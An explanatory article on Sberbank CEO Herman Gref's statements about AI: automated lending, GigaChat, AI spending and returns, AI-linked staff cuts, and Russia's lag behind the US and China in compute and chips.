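# Herman Gref's views on AI and AGI, and Sber's transformation into an AI company

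## Who is Herman Gref, and how did he turn Sberbank into an AI company?

Herman Gref (also spelled German Gref) is a Russian banker who trained as a lawyer. He was economy minister from 2000 to 2007 and has headed Sberbank, the country's largest bank, since 2007. The state owns just over half of Sberbank's shares, and foreign journalists often call the bank state-run, as in Fortune's *The CEO of a state-run Russian banking giant admits the economy shows* (2024). Under Gref, Sberbank has become one of Russia's main AI developers. It makes GigaChat, a family of large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and can write, summarise and program), and an assistant of the same name that runs on them.

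Gref has direct access to President Vladimir Putin, and some of his best-known remarks on AI come from their public exchanges. At a televised Kremlin event in July 2023, he told Putin that the bank got back about $3 billion a year on the $1 billion it put into AI. Putin ranked AI with the Soviet atomic and missile projects, according to Soldatkin and Marrow's Reuters report, *Sberbank CEO tells Putin of huge returns on its AI investments*. Interfax's *Investments in Artificial Intelligence provide threefold payback* reports that Putin also asked whether AI would one day replace Gref as head of the bank. Gref said he hoped it wouldn't happen in his lifetime, but thought everything was moving that way. At AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference, in November 2025, Putin asked whether the bank would invest in satellites. The Moscow Times' *Sberbank Using AI to Cut 20% of Staff by End of 2025*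 (2025) reports that Gref replied that AI left little room for anything else, called it "an extremely expensive toy", and announced large staff cuts in the same exchange.

### From credit scoring to GigaChat

The bank dates its AI work from 2012. According to its chronology in Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions*, it invested heavily from 2018 to 2022 while building AI into all its business, and in 2023 it entered a stage it calls "AI as the basis for business". Gref dates the start slightly earlier. In July 2023 he spoke of 12 or 13 years of large investment.

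The early systems were machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past cases and use them to sort new ones. The bank used them mainly to estimate which borrowers would repay. In September 2016, Gref told an audience at Moscow's Higher School of Economics that computers now made about half of the decisions that people had made five years before, and that AI would make 80% of all the bank's decisions in about another five years, The Moscow Times reported.

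In 2020 the bank shortened its brand name to Sber and used it for both the bank and its technology businesses. It wanted to look like a technology company with a banking licence. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sber opened a first version of GigaChat to testers. The November 2023 date in TASS's *Financial effect from AI use over $3.8 bln in Sber last year* refers to a later presentation. At AI Journey in 2025 Sber released two GigaChat models, Ultra Preview and Lightning, for anyone to use, along with models for speech recognition and video.

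Sber's latest step is the AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by itself. One agent, described in Sber's 2025 slides *AI агент по вопросам задолженности кредитных карт*, handles customers' questions about credit card debt. In December 2025 Gref told investors that hundreds of agents were working in the bank's key processes and that more than a thousand were in development, some of them in teams where each agent has its own role. Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025) reports these figures but translates "agents" as "assistants".

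Soldatkin and Marrow credit Gref with overseeing the investments that remade the image of a former Soviet savings bank. His visible role is to set targets, commit the money and defend the spending to the president and the shareholders. Others build the technology. Andrey Belevtsev, a senior vice president, heads technology development and explains the GigaChat family and the research around it in Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта's *Sberbank Summarized the Company's Research Activities in 2025* (2026), a page from a Russian AI industry association. Alexander Vedyakhin, the first deputy chairman, has often reported what AI earns, and Taras Skvortsov, the chief financial officer, explains the budget. In 2019 the bank was already describing its "AI transformation" as a job for the entire management, according to Banks.am's *Digital transformation* (2019).

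### How a loan decision passes from employee to model

In a bank that lends by hand, an employee collects the applicant's papers, judges the risk and passes the file to a superior or a committee. A scoring model takes over the judging. Its developers feed it past loans, each with a label (repaid or not), and it learns which features of a borrower go with default. For a new applicant it then produces a probability of default, from which the bank can work out an expected loss:

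expected loss = probability of default × share of the loan lost in a default × amount outstanding

If a loan of 1 million rubles has a 3% chance of default, and the bank would lose 60% of the money in a default, the expected loss is 18,000 rubles. A rule compares that loss with the interest the loan would bring in, then approves the loan, refuses it or changes its interest rate.

Banks usually automate lending decisions gradually. At first, employees use the system's score as advice. Later, the system decides the clear cases alone and sends the rest to employees, who eventually see only the kinds of loan it doesn't cover. Sberbank appears to have followed a similar course. In November 2023, Gref said that "plain vanilla" loans already went through without human involvement, but project finance (large loans repaid from a single project's future income) did not.

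*Data Science для Банка* (2017), a slide deck from the software company SAP, describes a credit-scoring system at "AO Sberbank" that used decision trees and neural networks. It cut the time to develop a model from three or four weeks to three or four hours, with similar quality. The parent bank is a PAO, a different legal form from an AO, so the case may come from a subsidiary.

Gref has often reported the share of loan decisions that are automated, but two of his statements seem inconsistent. In November 2023 he put the share at 60% of all loans, with goals of 85% and then 100%. In March 2024, according to a Reuters story in Cyprus Mail, he said that AI made every decision on consumer credit, mortgages and car loans but only 40% of those on corporate lending, which should rise to 60% by the end of that year and 80% by the end of 2026. Consumer loans far outnumber corporate ones, so the share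 of all loans should have been near 100%. Perhaps the 60% was a share of the money lent, or covered only companies, but Gref did not specify.

Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the shares were 99.9% for individuals and an average of 75% for companies, excluding two products. A decision on a company took five to seven minutes. At Sber's Investor Day in November 2026, Gref said that the corporate target for the end of the year had been 75% and that the bank was heading for about 80%. Lenta.ru's *Греф отказался считать нейросети магией* (2026) presents this as a high result, but 80% was the goal Gref had set in March 2024, and by his own figures the bank had already reached the lower 75% target in February.

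### Does the model decide better?

Gref's main evidence that it does is the cost of risk, which is the amount a bank sets aside for bad loans over a year as a share of its loan book. Gref simply calls it losses. In February 2026 he said it was 60% lower than in manual processes. If loans that people approve cost the bank 2% of their value each year, loans that the model approves would cost 0.8%.

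The direction of the claim is plausible, since lenders everywhere use statistical scoring because it tends to beat unaided judgement on standard loans. But Sberbank gave its models the simple loans first and left the unusual ones to people, so some of the 60% may reflect differences in the loans rather than in how they were approved. Gref did not cite a fair test with his figure, such as one that compared similar loans from the same months or assigned applications to models or people at random.

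Automated lending has also cost the bank money. In 2019 Gref said that errors by AI had lost it billions of rubles. A fault in a model can do more damage than one employee's misjudgment because it repeats in every application the model handles until someone notices. In November 2026, by contrast, Gref told investors that AI decides "significantly more rationally" because it is independent, and that it is also faster, more accurate and less prone to losses, according to ПРАЙМ's *Греф назвал решения искусственного интеллекта рациональными и независимыми* (2026), a report from the business news agency Prime. The two statements are compatible, since a system can make better decisions on average and still occasionally cause large losses. But investors can learn little about those occasional losses from an average such as the cost of risk, and "independent" overstates the case for a model trained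 on the bank's own past loans.

Gref is more careful about agents. At GigaConf, Sber's technology conference, in September 2026, he said that agent systems had been accurate in at most 55% of cases a year earlier. He said they now carried out tasks reliably, but how far one could trust them with complex tasks was "a big question", and each company had to weigh the risk for itself. He thought large models had already overtaken the best human experts in finance, but still needed work before a bank could rely on them as it relies on conventional systems that it has refined over decades. ПРАЙМ's *Греф* (2026) reports the speech.

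Treating the two kinds of system differently makes good technical sense. A scoring model gives one answer to one narrow question, and the bank can check its answers against millions of loans with known outcomes. An agent strings many steps together, and errors add up. If a task depends on all ten of its steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

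This makes one of his November statements harder to reconcile with the September warning. He told investors that by the end of 2029 "we see our organisation as fully autonomous", though he added that people would still manage that autonomy. Lenta.ru reported nearly the opposite from the same event, that the company does not expect to become more autonomous by 2029. ПРАЙМ quotes him directly and Lenta.ru only paraphrases, so ПРАЙМ's version deserves more weight. But he also said that AI could not yet be trusted to rethink the basis of the business model, a remark that ПРАЙМ's *Греф рассказал, что пока нельзя доверить ИИ* (2026) used for its headline.

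### What AI costs and what it brings in

Gref regularly gives figures for Sber's spending on AI and for the "AI effect", Sber's own estimate of the money AI earns or saves it in a year. He has listed the effect's parts as extra revenue from personal offers, better pricing, lower credit risk and lower costs. Any such estimate depends a good deal on what one assumes about how Sberbank would have done without the models.

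Gref gave journalists the spending figures for 2024 to 2026 at AI Journey in November 2025, as reported in Interfax's *Sberbank to increase investments in AI to 350 bln rubles in 2026* (2025). The $1 billion for 2023 is the annual figure he gave Putin in July 2023. The figures for the effect come from several occasions, including his appearance before the upper house of parliament, reported in Interfax's *Sberbank plans to earn 450 bln rubles in 2024 by implementing AI* (2024).

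| Year | Spending on AI (billion rubles) | AI effect (billion rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | about 42 |
| 2022 | – | 250 |
| 2023 | about $1 billion | over 350 |
| 2024 | just over 100 | about 450 (plan) |
| 2025 | 150 | 450 (plan) |
| 2026 | 350 (plan) | 550 (forecast) |

The threefold return that Gref reported to Putin in 2023 agrees with this series, since $3 billion was then roughly 270 billion rubles, close to the 250 billion that Vedyakhin gave for 2022. The "$1 billion annually" that The Moscow Times reported in November 2025 agrees less well, since that year's 150 billion rubles was nearly $1.9 billion at about 80 rubles to the dollar.

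Two of the multi-year totals seem to have the wrong dates. Reuters reported in March 2024 that Sberbank expected about 800 billion rubles of profit from AI in 2024–2026, or some 270 billion a year, well below what the bank said it had made in 2023. About a week earlier, TASS had quoted Gref giving the same 800 billion as the result for 2021–2023. That total fits the figures of 250 billion for 2022 and 350 billion for 2023, leaving a believable 200 billion for 2021. The forecast in the Reuters story is therefore probably the earlier result with the wrong dates.

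The other is the 1.4 trillion rubles that Gref expected for 2024 and 2025 together, according to Interfax in November 2025. The bank's plans for those two years add up to 900 billion. Adding the 550 billion forecast for 2026 brings the sum to 1.45 trillion, so he almost certainly meant three years. His next statement supports this reading. On 12 November 2026 he told investors that AI had earned the bank about 1.5 trillion rubles over the past three years, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк за три года заработал 1,5 триллиона рублей на ИИ, заявил Греф* (2026). That is also the closest thing to an actual result for 2026. If 2024 and 2025 went to plan, it leaves about 600 billion for 2026, which is in line with the forecast, given that the total is approximate and the year still had seven weeks to run.

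Sources differ on which years the 600 billion rubles of spending covers. Gref's three yearly figures add up to that total for 2024–2026, but three weeks later Skvortsov told investors that the bank would invest around 600 billion in 2026–2028. The newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Сбербанк потратится на ИИ в необъявленных объемах* (2026) agrees with Gref, placing the sum in the strategy that ended in 2026. On either dating, the plans have grown since March 2024, when the bank was talking of a little over 450 billion rubles over three years for all its information technology.

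The effect in the table is about 4.5 times the spending in 2024, 3 times in 2025 and 1.6 times in 2026, but these ratios don't measure the return on that spending because the two columns cover different things. Gref said in November 2025 that practically all the new money would go into generative AI, the models that produce text, images or code, while the payoff would come "from artificial intelligence as a whole". Most of that whole is presumably the older systems for scoring, pricing and fraud detection, which the bank paid for years ago.

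Working out the return on generative AI would require splitting AI's financial effect by type of model, and Sber publishes only the total. Suppose the older models bring in 450 billion rubles in 2026, as much as all of Sber's AI was expected to bring in the year before. Generative AI would then account for 100 billion of the forecast 550 billion, on spending of 350 billion. But the total would be the same if the older models improved enough to bring in all 550 billion and generative AI added nothing, or if they slipped to 350 billion and generative AI added 200 billion. Timing also complicates the calculation, because a model that Sber trains in 2026 may not pay for itself until 2028.

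Gref openly says that this return is negative so far. In December 2024 he expected generative AI to start paying off within two to three years and the bank to begin making money from it in 2026–2027. In November 2026 he told investors that it was not yet paying off for Sber or for any company in the world that builds it. He said the bank was saved by having started with AI so long ago, and he called its AI spending as a whole "absolutely" recoverable. He also warned that the balance between AI's income and costs would worsen from 2027 to 2029, because investment would grow faster than the return. According to Lenta.ru's *Греф предсказал снижение выгоды от внедрения ИИ* (2026), he gave two reasons for continuing to invest. Sber could not carry out its strategy otherwise, and investing too little would cost more than investing too much, a view he borrowed from the head of Google.

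Few outsiders have checked these claims. Soldatkin and Marrow noted in 2023 that Gref had not said which lines of business the AI money came from, and that Sberbank disclosed little about its technology arm. Research on other banks also gives some reason for caution. Mihov and McLemore write in *Does AI Cause Higher Operational Losses at Banks?*, a piece for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that earlier studies tie AI to higher sales and better products but offer surprisingly little evidence that it makes firms more efficient. This is more relevant to Gref's claims about cost savings than to those about credit losses, because the case for using models to reduce credit losses is older and stronger.

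Sber's accounts show that its non-banking businesses lose money overall. Коммерсантъ, citing the accounts, reports that they brought in 419.3 billion rubles in the first nine months of 2026 and cost almost 536 billion, a slightly wider gap than a year earlier. The figures don't measure the results of AI, and the loss does not refute the AI effect, because most of that effect should arise inside the bank. Gref has promised to close or sell any business that will not become profitable in the medium term, unless it is strategic. AI evidently counts as strategic. The 2027–2029 plan he presented in November 2026 focuses mainly on AI and includes more investment in data centres. Unlike the previous plan, it gives no figure for AI spending.

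## Which jobs does he say AI will replace at the bank, and which will it leave?

Gref expects AI to take over the bank's routine work, which he now says includes much of what managers do. He would leave people to set goals, make the final choices and take responsibility for the results.

Gref has been predicting job losses for a decade. In a 2016 speech, he said AI would soon make 80% of the bank's decisions and would cause "tens of thousands of people to lose their job", The Moscow Times reported. In July 2017 he advised law students in Kaliningrad to forget their profession. He said 450 lawyers who drafted the bank's claims had gone the year before, and that a neural network now did the drafting better.

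Sber's headcount, which covers the whole group, allows a rough test of the 2016 forecast.

| Date | Employees of the group |
|---|---|
| End of 2016 | about 325,000 |
| End of 2019 | about 281,000 |
| End of 2023 | about 297,000 |
| End of 2024 | 308,092 |
| 30 September 2025 | 294,578 |
| End of 2025 | 291,795 |
| 31 March 2026 | about 289,700 |

The group shrank by some 44,000 people in the three years after the speech, but this only partly supports Gref's prediction, because some of the fall came from the 2019 sale of DenizBank, a Turkish subsidiary. The total then climbed for several years. Meduza's *Russian banks ramped up hiring and raised pay faster than inflation* (2025) puts Sberbank's staff growth in 2024 at 3.9% (the 2023 figure in the table is calculated from this), against 5.5% for Russia's largest banks together. After eight years of automation, Sber had only about 5% fewer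 people, but the total can't show how many jobs AI removed, because the group may have hired programmers and couriers while cutting clerks.

### A fifth of which staff?

The sharpest fall since then came in 2025. At AI Journey that November, Gref told Putin that Sber had used "a multi-agent AI system to cut 20% of the staff we analyzed", in The Moscow Times' translation, and would finish the cuts by 1 January. According to *Sber to Cut Nearly 20% of Staff by Jan. 1*, an automated news digest from Particle.news, the system proposed closing projects it rated ineffective, and the jobs attached to those projects were cut too. Gref told reporters that human experts had reviewed the system's assessments and found them more than 80% accurate.

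Even with that accuracy, half of the projects the system flags could be sound. Suppose that 20 of 100 projects are failing and the system judges 80% of each kind correctly. It will flag 16 of the 20 failing projects and 16 of the 80 sound ones. Gref didn't say how many such mistakes the experts caught before the dismissals, so we can't tell whether anyone lost a job because of one.

Putin objected to the language. "There are no inefficient employees, only employees you have managed poorly," he told Gref, who accepted part of the blame, according to Particle.news. Putin had just urged the bank to use AI to cut non-essential spending.

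Интерфакс's *Сбер сократил 65% позиций кураторов отделений в регионах за счет внедрения ИИ* (2026) describes the 2025 cut as 20% of the central apparatus, meaning head office. The Moscow Times took the 20% to mean a fifth of all Sberbank's employees, which would have been nearly 62,000 people. The head office reading fits Sber's accounts for 2025, which show that staff numbers fell by 16,297, or 5.3%. Gref has said that about 200,000 people work in the bank's network, which leaves roughly 100,000 elsewhere in the group, including subsidiaries, so a fifth of head office is at most about 20,000 people and probably far fewer.

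Gref was unclear again in February 2026. "We reduced 20% of our staff last year, 20% of engineers," he told a congress on public administration, according to the Russian news site www1.ru. He said this would have been unthinkable three years earlier, because the number of engineers was growing exponentially. He spoke of cutting "living people" and called it a shock inside the company. He said the bank had paused the cuts but in principle needed to continue them. Since the November announcement covered head office and the project teams that develop products, the engineers were most likely part of that group. He may also have meant that the number of engineers had fallen by a fifth, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

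The timing is also a little odd, because more than four fifths of the year's fall in headcount had happened by the end of September, seven weeks before Gref's announcement. Either the bank had already made most of the cuts, or most of the people who left that year left for other reasons.

### The managers over the branches

Gref announced another cut in June 2026 at a forum of the bank's corporate university: "We have cut management personnel by 65%." The press office explained that he meant regional managers who oversee branches, and that most had moved to new roles within the company. Эксперт's *Герман Греф сообщил о сокращении 65% региональных управленцев за счет внедрения ИИ* (2026) adds that the bank would not disclose how many had moved and how many had lost their jobs.

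Sber replaced them with a program it calls its intelligent management system. As Gref described it to the forum, the system monitors the bank's data in real time for deviations from the norm. When it finds one, it assigns the correction to the responsible manager as a task for the coming week, or for the next day if it is urgent. If nobody fixes the problem, the system reports it to increasingly senior managers until somebody does. This is a good part of a regional supervisor's job, which would explain why the bank needs fewer of them.

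Gref supports his claim that the system does the job better partly with an anecdote about a senior executive who had refused to adopt it. The bank therefore planned to run the system and "a very experienced chairman" side by side for six months. After three months, the executive conceded that he had "zero chance" of competing. He later entered government service and, Gref said, took the system with him. Gref also said the system had cut operational errors about fourfold. Эксперт gives the reduction as 20%, but in the fuller quotation from Интерфакс, Gref mentions 20% only as a cut that would already be valuable.

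A further claim, that staff productivity had risen by 40%, is hard to check without knowing the period or the measure. A crude comparison from Sber's accounts is operating income per employee, which rose by about 19% in 2025, using year-end staff numbers and without adjusting for inflation. Much of that came from higher net interest income, which depends on interest rates and the size of the loan book as well as on how well people work.

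### How much of this did AI cause?

The regional managers are the clearest case of AI replacing jobs, because software now does much of what they did. In the head-office cuts, by Gref's account, AI helped the bank choose which projects to close. It did not have to do the work of the people who left, because the bank no longer wanted that work done. Most banks would close weak projects in a bad year even without AI.

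Economic growth slowed from 4.9% to 1% in 2025, which Gref blamed on very high real interest rates and external restrictions, according to Interfax's *Sberbank awaits faster move towards 12% key rate* (2026). A week after Gref's announcement, The Moscow Times (2025) reported that VTB, a rival bank with about 112,000 employees, had announced it would cut "a few percent" of its staff. Sber's 5.3% cut is close to that. But Sber's profit rose by 8% in 2025, so it was not cutting staff because it had run short of money.

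Some of Sber's job cuts began well before Gref gave AI as the reason. In January 2025, Meduza (2025) reported lay-offs at four companies in Ecom.tech, Sber's e-commerce technology group. A manager at one of them, the delivery service Kuper, said that Ecom.tech planned to cut about 20% of its 8,000 IT workers. The IT Workers' Union put the losses higher, at 30–50% of the four companies' employees. Managers told staff that the reason was "resource optimization" or "budget cuts and orders from above", and one said that the companies had to show a profit. Charter 97's *Russian Sberbank Starts Mass Lay-Offs Following Gazprom* (2025), citing the trade publication CNews, reports that Kuper had already dismissed about 200 of its 1,000 IT specialists. Nobody in these accounts mentions AI. If Gref's "20% of engineers" includes these people, part of his figure has little to do with AI.

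Branch closures must explain some of the rest. The bank had 11,524 offices at the end of 2024 and 10,638 a year later. But in October 2026 Gref said Sber was not giving up service in traditional branches for now, according to the business newspaper Ведомости.

Sber may also have cut jobs to help pay for AI. After telling Putin how expensive AI was, Gref said that closing projects and dismissing people "frees up resources". An employee dismissed to free up money for chips has, in a sense, lost a job to AI, even if no model can do that job. Sber's total staff and administrative costs still rose by 16% in 2025, when average wages in Russia rose by about 14%.

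Sber has not broken down the 16,297 by cause. On this evidence, AI was the main reason for removing the regional supervisors, while in the larger cuts of 2025 Sber mostly used it to choose what to close. The engineers' case is the hardest to judge, because AI can now write much of their code and Gref expects it to take over more.

### What he leaves to people

In June 2026, Gref said that people would set goals, make decisions and take responsibility for the outcome, according to www1.ru's *Gref Announces a New Era of Management*. He repeated the list at a Sber conference on 4 December, adding that technology "will take all the routine, but not choice", as Коммерсантъ reported. In September he told Lenta.ru that AI could in time replace all work that follows an algorithm, but that creativity, understanding people's needs and emotions, and the questions "what to do?" and "why?" would stay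 human.

In November, Gref told investors that AI would gradually take over writing code and developing new products, ПРАЙМ reported. People would still innovate, work on new business models and study what clients need. He said their role would "paradoxically" grow, because he did not yet trust AI with the business model itself.

Gref thinks chief executives' jobs are safe for longer. "I'm not very worried about my own job yet," he told a start-up summit in Moscow in September 2026. He did not expect AI to be able to replace the head of a company within ten years, according to the state news agency РИА Новости. This was a firmer answer than he gave Putin in 2023.

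This is hard to reconcile with what he said in February, at the same congress where he described the lay-offs as a shock. He told the audience that, looking five years ahead, he did not see any function in banking that could not become autonomous. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he said, according to Interfax. On that timetable, AI could run every function by early 2031, yet the chief executive would stay until at least 2036.

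One can reconcile the statements by separating processes from their purposes. Issuing a loan and checking a branch's results are processes. Deciding whether the bank should lend to small firms at all, or open a delivery business, is a choice about purpose. On this reading, the "decisions" Gref leaves to people are choices about purpose, which is consistent with AI already making nearly all decisions about loans to individuals. This reading also fits his promise to investors that people would still manage the autonomous organisation he expects by the end of 2029.

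On this reading, though, few jobs are safe. A bank with 290,000 employees needs few people to choose its business model, and the experience of its regional managers has already shown that supervising others is not a protected task. Gref said that the role of "qualified people" would grow, which means they will matter more but leaves open how many of them the bank will need. His answer for most employees lies outside banking.

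### New work, and the case for productivity

At the September summit he said heads of large companies had to think about what would become of their staff. He was spending much of his time thinking up new businesses to employ bank staff freed up by automation. Вести.Ру, a state broadcaster's news site, reports that he had in mind a network of about 200,000 people.

Neither report names a business or gives a number of jobs. Sber's existing non-banking businesses lose money overall, and one of them, Ecom.tech, was laying off staff in early 2025. An employee who has spent years advising customers in a provincial branch cannot easily become a developer, and delivery work may pay less. Gref's best precedent is the transfer of most regional managers to other roles, but they were a small group and the bank has not said what they do now.

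Gref argues more broadly that Russia has too few workers to keep people in jobs a machine could do. An economy's growth is roughly the growth in its number of workers plus the growth in output per worker, so if employers have nobody left to hire, nearly all growth has to come from output per worker. At the St Petersburg economic forum in June 2026, he said that unemployment was at a historic low, factories were already running near capacity, and productivity was growing too slowly to make up for these limits (TASS, 2026). In December he concluded that there was "only one way out", higher productivity, and that AI was the main tool for achieving it.

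The premise that labour is scarce is sound. Unemployment averaged 2.2% in 2025, according to Sber's accounts, which attribute much of that year's wage growth to the shortage of workers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Labor in Russia* (2025), from the Network of BRICS Scientific Research Institutes of Labor, describes a shrinking working-age population and a shortage that has grown since 2023. In such a market, people who leave a bank should find new work more easily than they would in a recession. But the shortage also raises a difficulty for Gref's plan, because the country may gain more if former bank employees go to employers who are short of staff than if Sber invents businesses to keep them.

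The step from productivity to AI is weaker. Firms can also raise output per worker with better machinery or management, and Gref told analysts in February that investment might pick up if the central bank's key rate, then 15.5%, fell to about 12%. Slides from the central bank, Банк России (2026), cite surveys in which companies report that AI has had a fairly small effect on productivity so far and an even smaller one on employment, though they expect larger gains over the next three years. In early September 2026, Gref put AI's effect on GDP at up to 1% and expected more only after 2030, according to a headline on Вести.Ру.

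## How far behind the United States and China does he say Russia is, and why?

Gref estimates that Russia is roughly half a year behind China in AI and a year behind the United States. He blames a shortage of compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models.

On 5 June 2026, at Sber's business breakfast during the St Petersburg economic forum, he said Russia was six to eight months behind China "by our estimates". He said the gap was not critical and came mainly from a lack of capacity. *Herman Gref on AI development gap*, on CEOInterviews, a site that compiles executives' public remarks, quotes him in Russian and adds that he called the United States the absolute leader, with China about half a year behind in developing AI but ahead in using it. TASS reported that he expected Russia's gap to narrow, and BFM.ru's *Греф: Россия входит в пятерку «клуба» лидеров по развитию ИИ*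 (2026) reported that he said it was already shrinking.

He was less hopeful at GigaConf in September. "We are still behind, and I'm afraid this lag will persist," he said, according to the Moscow radio station Говорит Москва. This time he put Russian models about six months behind Chinese ones "by all estimates". Life.ru's *Греф: Российские ИИ отстают от китайских примерно на полгода* (2026) reports that he put China about as far behind the United States. Two weeks later Anton Frolov, Sber's senior vice president in charge of generative AI, gave the state broadcaster Вести matching figures and said the lag was "not fatal".

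| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Russia behind China | China behind the US | Russia behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Gref | 6–8 months | about 6 months | 12–14 months (implied) |
| 24 September | Gref | about 6 months | about 6 months | about 12 months (implied) |
| 9 October | Frolov | about 6 months | about 6 months (implied) | about 12 months |

A gap in months shows how long ago the leader's models were as good as the follower's are now. By Gref's September figures, Russian models were as good as Chinese models from March 2026. If China was also six months behind the United States in March, those Chinese models matched American ones from September 2025, which would put Russia a year behind the United States.

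Between June and September, Gref's estimate of the gap fell slightly, but his forecast got worse. The drop means little, since "six to eight" and "about six" are both round guesses. Others in the industry shared his pessimism. At an information security summit on 29 September, participants agreed that Russia was behind and that the gap would grow for lack of compute, BFM.ru reported. Gref told a cybersecurity conference that developing Russian AI was far from easy in present conditions. Alexander Krainov, who directs AI development at Yandex, Sber's main Russian rival in language models, agreed with him, according to BFM.ru.

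A six-month lag also represents more progress than it used to. At AI Journey on 26 November, Gref said that AI had made more progress in 2026 than in at least the three previous years, and that progress had sped up two to three times, according to РИА Новости's *Греф отметил прогресс в развитии ИИ в 2026 году* (2026). If the leaders used to gain one point a month on some test and now gain two or three, a follower six months behind used to trail by 6 points and now trails by 12 to 18. But a country that stays six months behind while the leaders speed up must be speeding up too, so keeping the gap constant would be something of an achievement.

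### Three countries or five?

At the June breakfast Gref said that Russia was "definitely among the five countries that belong to this club". He cited its national models and its companies and teams with all the skills needed to develop foundational models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. About a week earlier, Putin had said Russia was one of only three countries able to develop their own AI models, which could be used in sensitive areas such as government and defence, according to Bryanski and Fabrichnaya's Reuters report, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*.

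The two men used nearly the same criterion, so at most one of their numbers can be right. Putin's is hard to defend, because Mistral in France and developers in South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have also trained their own large models. A stricter criterion, such as making the chips as well as the models, would shorten the list but also exclude Russia.

Gref's "five" is a more modest claim, though the same examples suggest that more than five countries qualify. The claim is also compatible with a large gap, because the fifth-ranked country can still be a year behind the first.

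### Why compute matters so much

Gref attributes the gap to computing power. He says the winner in AI is now whoever can run many experiments in parallel, which takes a great deal of computing power. Chinese companies can use far more of it than Russian ones, and American companies have more still. He said at GigaConf that Russian teams are otherwise as good as the Chinese.

An experiment here usually means training a small model to test one idea, such as a different mix of texts or a change in the model's internal design. Developers keep the ideas that work and combine them in a large model. Suppose two equally talented teams each have 100 ideas to try, and each test occupies 1,000 chips for a week. A team with 10,000 chips can run ten tests at a time and finish in 10 weeks. A team with 2,000 chips needs 50 weeks, so it falls 40 weeks behind. In practice, the team with fewer chips would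 save time by skipping the less promising ideas, but it would miss some that would have worked. It also needs chips to train the final model and answer users' questions.

The argument is good, and it explains both gaps with a single cause. Krainov and Frolov also blame limited access to computing power or chips. But all three work for companies that want more chips, and it is easier for them to blame a shortage than a weaker team. The claim that Russian teams are otherwise equal is the least certain part. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists had left the country that year and were still abroad. Some of them presumably worked on AI.

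If compute decides the race, Russia should be more than six months behind, because it has so little. Frolov explains the small gap by saying that following is cheaper than leading, since developers who start later can see what worked for others and skip much of the search. He thinks Sber does its work 100 times more cheaply, not 10, though he gave this as an impression rather than a measurement.

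If Frolov is right, Russia's lag is smaller than the difference in chips would suggest, but also harder to close. A follower can move quickly as long as the leaders publish their methods or release their models, but once it catches up, it has to run its own experiments. That would fit Gref's fear in September better than his optimism in June.

### What the sanctions block

Western governments have restricted both Sber's finances and its supply of chips. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Treasury ordered American banks to close the accounts through which Sberbank made dollar payments. It put Gref on its sanctions list on 24 March and added the bank on 6 April, which froze the bank's American assets and barred Americans from dealing with it. Britain sanctioned Gref and the bank on the same two dates. In June 2022 the European Union cut Sberbank off from SWIFT, the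 messaging network that banks use for international payments.

Export controls harm Russian AI more directly. Since February 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to send advanced chips to Russia, and its policy is to refuse applications. The rule also covers many goods made outside the United States with American technology or software, including chips from Nvidia, the leading supplier for AI, which a Taiwanese company manufactures. Resellers in third countries still get some chips into Russia, but a large model needs thousands of them working together, and that many are much harder to buy this way.

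The chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform many simple calculations at once. In 2023 Gref acknowledged that GPUs were the hardest hardware for Russia to replace, Reuters reported. Software is part of the difficulty. Vedyakhin, his first deputy, told Bryanski and Fabrichnaya that one secret of Nvidia's success was CUDA, the software for programming its chips, which had become the industry standard. A company that buys another maker's chips may therefore have to rewrite and retest working programs.

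Sber's best-documented machines, the supercomputers Christofari (2019) and Christofari Neo (2021), predate these restrictions. Both run on Nvidia chips, and the newer one has about 800. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* (2026), the bank now relies on stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian hardware that is not yet competitive for the most advanced AI. This is consistent with Gref's account of a shortage, but it does not show Sber's total capacity.

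### Chips from China, and from Sber itself

On 20 May 2026, during Putin's visit to China, Gref told Russian state television that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. He did not say which ones, according to Bryanski's report for Reuters. The obvious candidate is the Ascend 950 family from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, though these chips still trail Nvidia's H200.

Sber would have to join a long queue for Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei aimed to make 750,000 of one version, the 950PR, in 2026, and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had ordered $5.6 billion worth, more than Sber's AI budget of about $4.3 billion for the year. Huawei's manufacturer also loses many chips to defects, and each chip takes about eight months to make. If work on a Russian order had begun the day Gref spoke, the chips would have arrived in January 2027.

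The 950PR would not solve the problem Gref describes, because Huawei designed it mainly for inference, which means running a finished model for users. The version for training, the 950DT, was not due until the last quarter of 2026, and other buyers also wanted it. Jin (2026), in *GPU Nvidia уже необязательны*, reported in September that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was preparing to buy 160,000 of Huawei's chips for a new data centre. That is 200 times as many as Christofari Neo has, though the chips are of different generations.

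Chinese manufacturers also raised the price of new AI chips by up to 50% in two months, partly because memory had become more expensive, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ за два месяца* (2026).

Sber does not appear to have announced a purchase since the talks. Ведомости's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reports that ready-made systems with Chinese GPUs may go on sale in Russia in 2027, but that companies in the market do not yet expect them to replace Nvidia on a large scale. In mid-November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) still described a "real microchip famine" among Russian firms.

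Sber is also investing in Russian chips. In January 2026 it bought 41.9% of Element, the country's largest electronics producer, for 27 billion rubles, and by the end of the summer it owned 49.8%, Коммерсантъ reports. Element makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, but mainly for defence and industry. Tom's Hardware adds that Russia's most advanced plans aim for 65-nanometre production by 2030, a process about 25 years behind the best. (The figure is a name for a generation of chipmaking, and smaller numbers are newer.)

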